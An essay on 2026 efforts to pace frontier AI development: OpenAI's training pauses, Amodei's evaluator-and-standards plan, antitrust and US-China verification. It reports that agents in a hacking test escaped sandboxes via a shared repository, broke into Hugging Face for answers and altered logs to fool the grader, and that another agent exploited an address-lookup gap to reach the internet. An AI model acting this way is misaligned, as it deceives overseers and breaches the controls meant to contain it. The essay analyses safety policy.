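In July OpenAI was testing an unreleased model on ExploitGym, an internal test of how well models exploit software vulnerabilities. The model's agents ran in sandboxes, which are meant to isolate them from other systems. But the agents communicated through a software repository that the sandboxes shared, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. Together they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, where they expected to find some of the answers. They then altered their activity records to fool the automated grader.

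On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) attributes the pause to the Hugging Face attack and to preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, with no end date.

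A written rule supported this pause but didn't set its details. The framework's April 2025 version requires adequate safeguards for a model with Critical capability even during development. OpenAI concluded on 7 August that Astra might have that capability, and it acted without waiting for proof. But OpenAI itself chose the two-week length and which training to stop. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the pause followed from a commitment to step in when capabilities outpace safety, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. He also wanted shared industry standards, but OpenAI didn't make its pause depend on them.

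OpenAI resumed training once it had secured its research environments, tested them by attacking them itself, and expanded its monitoring. It also adopted a rule that staff should pause the activity that caused a serious alert if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it covers, so restraint continues to use some of OpenAI's resources after the pause.

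OpenAI's rivals kept going. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts the company with Meta, and Anthropic finished training two more internal models between August and October. OpenAI didn't lose much. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, and that demand was so heavy it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. The halt in subscriptions complicates any rival trigger based on a company's visible pace, because a shortage of computing power and deliberate restraint can look the same from outside.

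Siddiqui also cites a Bloomberg report that Altman had told staff he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival companies.

### Amodei's three steps and the replies

Amodei (2026) made his own proposal the next day in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also thought every developer should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the whole internet. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Now he believed that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

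His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

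In one form the limits could take, described in NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, a model that reached a set capability level would have to show specific safety properties before its developer could advance or release it. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* reports that Amodei suggested four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons up to a full pause.

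Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did. A company can take this step alone because hosting evaluators reduces its secrecy somewhat but barely slows it down. Hosting them also makes the later steps more credible, since companies could check each other's restraint.

Altman replied the same day that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. He set no condition, and a day later added that companies needn't wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to begin. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* quotes Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, as writing "Dario is right", but reports no specific commitment from him. Hassabis agreed too. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported independent auditors and wanted mechanisms to "make this more than just talk".

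As reported, only Altman's reply commits to hosting evaluators, and none of the replies commits to a slower pace. They do suggest that the companies might prefer a joint slowdown to a joint race, which an assurance game requires, but a company can easily agree in public without intending to slow down.

### A second pause at OpenAI

Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that on 20 September an OpenAI agent in training was trying to identify the author of a blog post, using only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the system that looks up internet addresses and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. It asked a test question, received the answer "The capital of France is Paris", and then sent 18 more.

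The 30-minute rule from August should have stopped this run quickly, but the automatic stop failed and staff were confused about whether the run should have ended. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. If a company can miss its own deadline by this much while trying to comply, a rival relying on its rules has to allow for honest failures as well as cheating.

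The wider pause was a new decision. OpenAI's safety case, its argument for why the training was safe, had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. After the incident, the company paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It abandoned the run in which the incident occurred, and would resume the other work once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system further.

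OpenAI restarted on 1 October, with no live internet access for frontier training. METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system the day before the company announced the restart, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. The condition for resuming was unusually specific, but it concerned one gap and some further testing, and OpenAI decided when it had done enough.

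By November the company had made such checks routine. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. It also reports that the company held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its standards.

### How evaluators could shorten the detection lag

Without inspectors, companies learn about a rival's progress mainly from the models it releases. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, a joint slowdown can fail if secret racing stays hidden for too long. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators can watch models during training, follow the company's decisions and speak to employees. Suppose a company breaks an agreement by starting a three-month training run, then uses the model internally for two months before releasing it. Without an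 evaluator, its rivals would find out after five months. If an evaluator noticed the run within two weeks and reported it two weeks later, the rivals would find out within about a month.

Evaluators don't always work that fast. METR took 11 weeks to study how quickly Anthropic's research was accelerating. Rivals also learn only what evaluators may publish, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists information about computing power and training among the things the company can't share publicly. That information would best reveal its pace. An evaluator could instead report only whether a company was keeping a stated commitment, such as not starting a large training run before an agreed date, but it would need permission to publish that answer quickly.

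By mid-October six METR employees had offices, equipment and access to internal systems at Anthropic, roughly what the company's own risk assessment teams have. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the evaluators can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models, and that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public without revealing the redacted material.

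Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which reviews biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, began its partnership with Anthropic without settled standards for access or reporting. Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, although Anthropic became more flexible as talks went on. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the evaluators but judges that neither company has given them the full employee-like access it promised, partly because both have intellectual property to protect.

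A rival trigger requires information about every important rival, so access at one company isn't enough. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page pact calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by company boards (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). President Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A pledge to work with outside evaluators is also weaker than a promise to treat them like employees.

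Evaluators also depend on staff who will talk to them. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust" over sensitive information. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that all three dispute this. Korbak says that talking to METR was his job and that the company objected to how he did it. The three also feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI denies that it fired them for raising safety concerns or speaking out.

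Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Even if OpenAI's account is right, employees now have a reason to be careful about what they tell an evaluator, and a secret project is harder to find when the people who know about it stay quiet. Five days after the announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. Clear rules about what employees may disclose would matter as much, because a private interview doesn't protect employees who aren't sure what they're allowed to say.

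### Anthropic delays its next model

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company had decided the next generation needed better alignment and security than it could yet provide, though no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller research projects continued, which will make up for part of the lost time.

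| Pause | What triggered it | Did a written rule require it? | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, two weeks, announced 18 August | The Hugging Face attack and signs of Critical hacking ability in Astra | In part: the rule called for safeguards, and OpenAI chose the length and scope | Stronger isolation, testing and monitoring |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | An agent reached the internet | Only for the run itself: the wider pause was a new decision | Closing the gap and further testing |
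| Anthropic, November to January | A higher internal standard, with no incident | No | Enough progress on security by January, or the delay continues |

None of these pauses was conditional on what a rival did. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A few hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Such limits might form part of a later agreement, but they were not a delay like Anthropic's.

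Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose almost half of it by stopping work completely for six weeks. Yet six weeks is only 6 to 12 percent of the extra year or two he had hoped to gain, and one company can't delay its work by a year or two alone without falling behind.

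Anthropic also bars any new model that advances the frontier from helping to develop its successors for 14 days, except on safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If training took no time, a 14-day wait would allow up to 26 generations of models a year, while the longer wait would allow four to six. The 14-day wait therefore does little to limit the pace so far, though it gives staff some time to study each model. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents these measures as experiments and doesn't promise to make them permanent, so a rival has little reason to slow down in return.

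### Antitrust law and the stock market

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. A joint promise to delay new models could look like such an agreement, and Amodei asked for limited exemptions. Altman's reply that companies needn't wait is sound for work they can do separately, such as hosting evaluators or publishing safety methods, but less convincing for a shared limit on the pace of development. Even a public offer to pause if rivals do carries some legal risk, because the Federal Trade Commission has brought cases over mere invitations to restrict competition.

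Legislation would avoid this problem, since companies that obey the same law don't need an agreement with each other. It would also bind companies that refuse to cooperate. But Amodei accepted that laws take time and wanted voluntary standards to develop in parallel, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports.

Investors add a different pressure. Anthropic began trading on 19 November, after raising $81.3 billion in the largest public offering in history. Its leaked prospectus had set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers took Amodei's September essay as marketing for the sale. Anthropic's decision to postpone its next major product in November, when it already had the money,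 is some evidence against that view. Altman said OpenAI would put off its own listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". But OpenAI was reportedly still seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who also want growth.

### Washington and Beijing

Trump rejected a slowdown within days of Amodei's essay. He called fear of AI a "hoax" and said, "Whoever wins AI, wins." *The New Indian Express* relates this to Roussel and colleagues' moratorium model, in which a larger advantage for the winner makes an agreement harder to sustain. A government that believes losing means losing everything will accept much greater danger before it stops. Two weeks later Trump brought the companies together for the accord, which mentions future "laws or regulations" only vaguely. Amodei signed it and called it "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies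 were taking responsibility for safety themselves.

China's *Global Times* described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The plan does ask China to cooperate while the United States tightens its controls on chips and protects its models from copying. *The New Indian Express* argues that greater fear of a catastrophe will persuade a trailing state to stop racing, but having fewer chips won't. Roussel and colleagues' model partly supports this. In the model, a wider lead makes the trailing side less willing to join a pause, but it can also let the leader pause alone. Chip controls may therefore help the United States slow down without China while making an agreement with China less likely.

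Verification is harder between states than between American companies. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because other countries couldn't reliably detect them from a distance. Amodei's model for a limit on recursive self-improvement is SALT, the American-Soviet talks that capped missiles, which satellites could count. But a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks from outside like one where it is answering customers' questions. Evaluators inside the building could tell the difference, but China would have to admit them. In his second essay, Amodei welcomed a smaller step, the White House's moves to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

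It is also unclear whether Amodei would still want the pause he favoured in January. In November he gave three reasons against stopping or pausing AI development: authoritarian states might develop it first, AI has great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. A pause that included everyone would address only the first of these. Mowshowitz asks him to say plainly whether he would support an indefinite pause if all relevant parties joined. The answer matters to rivals, because a company that prefers a slowdown to a full stop might sign an agreement to slow down but refuse a stricter one.

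### Who gains from a slower race

*The American Conservative* argues that Amodei's proposals would create a cartel, because established companies can afford regulation that would crush newcomers. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the video company Argil, adds that incumbents would help write the rules and that nobody would watch the regulators. Amodei's proposed law would apply only to frontier companies. This would spare small firms, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because a newcomer would become subject to the rules just as it became a serious competitor.

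A slowdown by the leaders alone would have the opposite effect, because followers could catch up. Incumbents gain only if the rules hold back everyone who reaches the frontier. Amodei is open about this, writing that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Critics can fairly call that self-interested. But some protection for companies that slow down would help make an agreement self-enforcing, because one that ruined the companies that kept it wouldn't last. The better test of the rules is whether their limits on a newcomer match the danger of its models.

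The critics also question whether METR is independent. It takes no money from AI companies, but one of its funders is Open Philanthropy, co-founded by Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. These connections are a reason to have more than one evaluator. They don't seem to have made METR lenient, since it publicly disputed the company's conclusion that Anthropic's July models fell short of the threshold for automated research. *The American Conservative* also writes that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion, but Anthropic says each company expects to invest at least that much over five years. Still, companies choose their own evaluators, and an evaluator that wants to be chosen again may hesitate to embarrass the company.

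### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

On the day Amodei announced the delay, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office sets out his plan to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

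Unlike a pact among democracies, the G20 includes both the United States and China. Disclosure and independent checks could also shorten the detection lag between states. But the plan is closer to a set of principles than to an if-then commitment, because it doesn't specify what level of danger or what conduct by a rival would oblige a country to act. The G20 also works by consensus, so either the United States or China could block the plan. If agreement takes until the end of Britain's presidency, it will come after the 6 to 12 months in which Amodei feared AI agents could become able to take over the internet.
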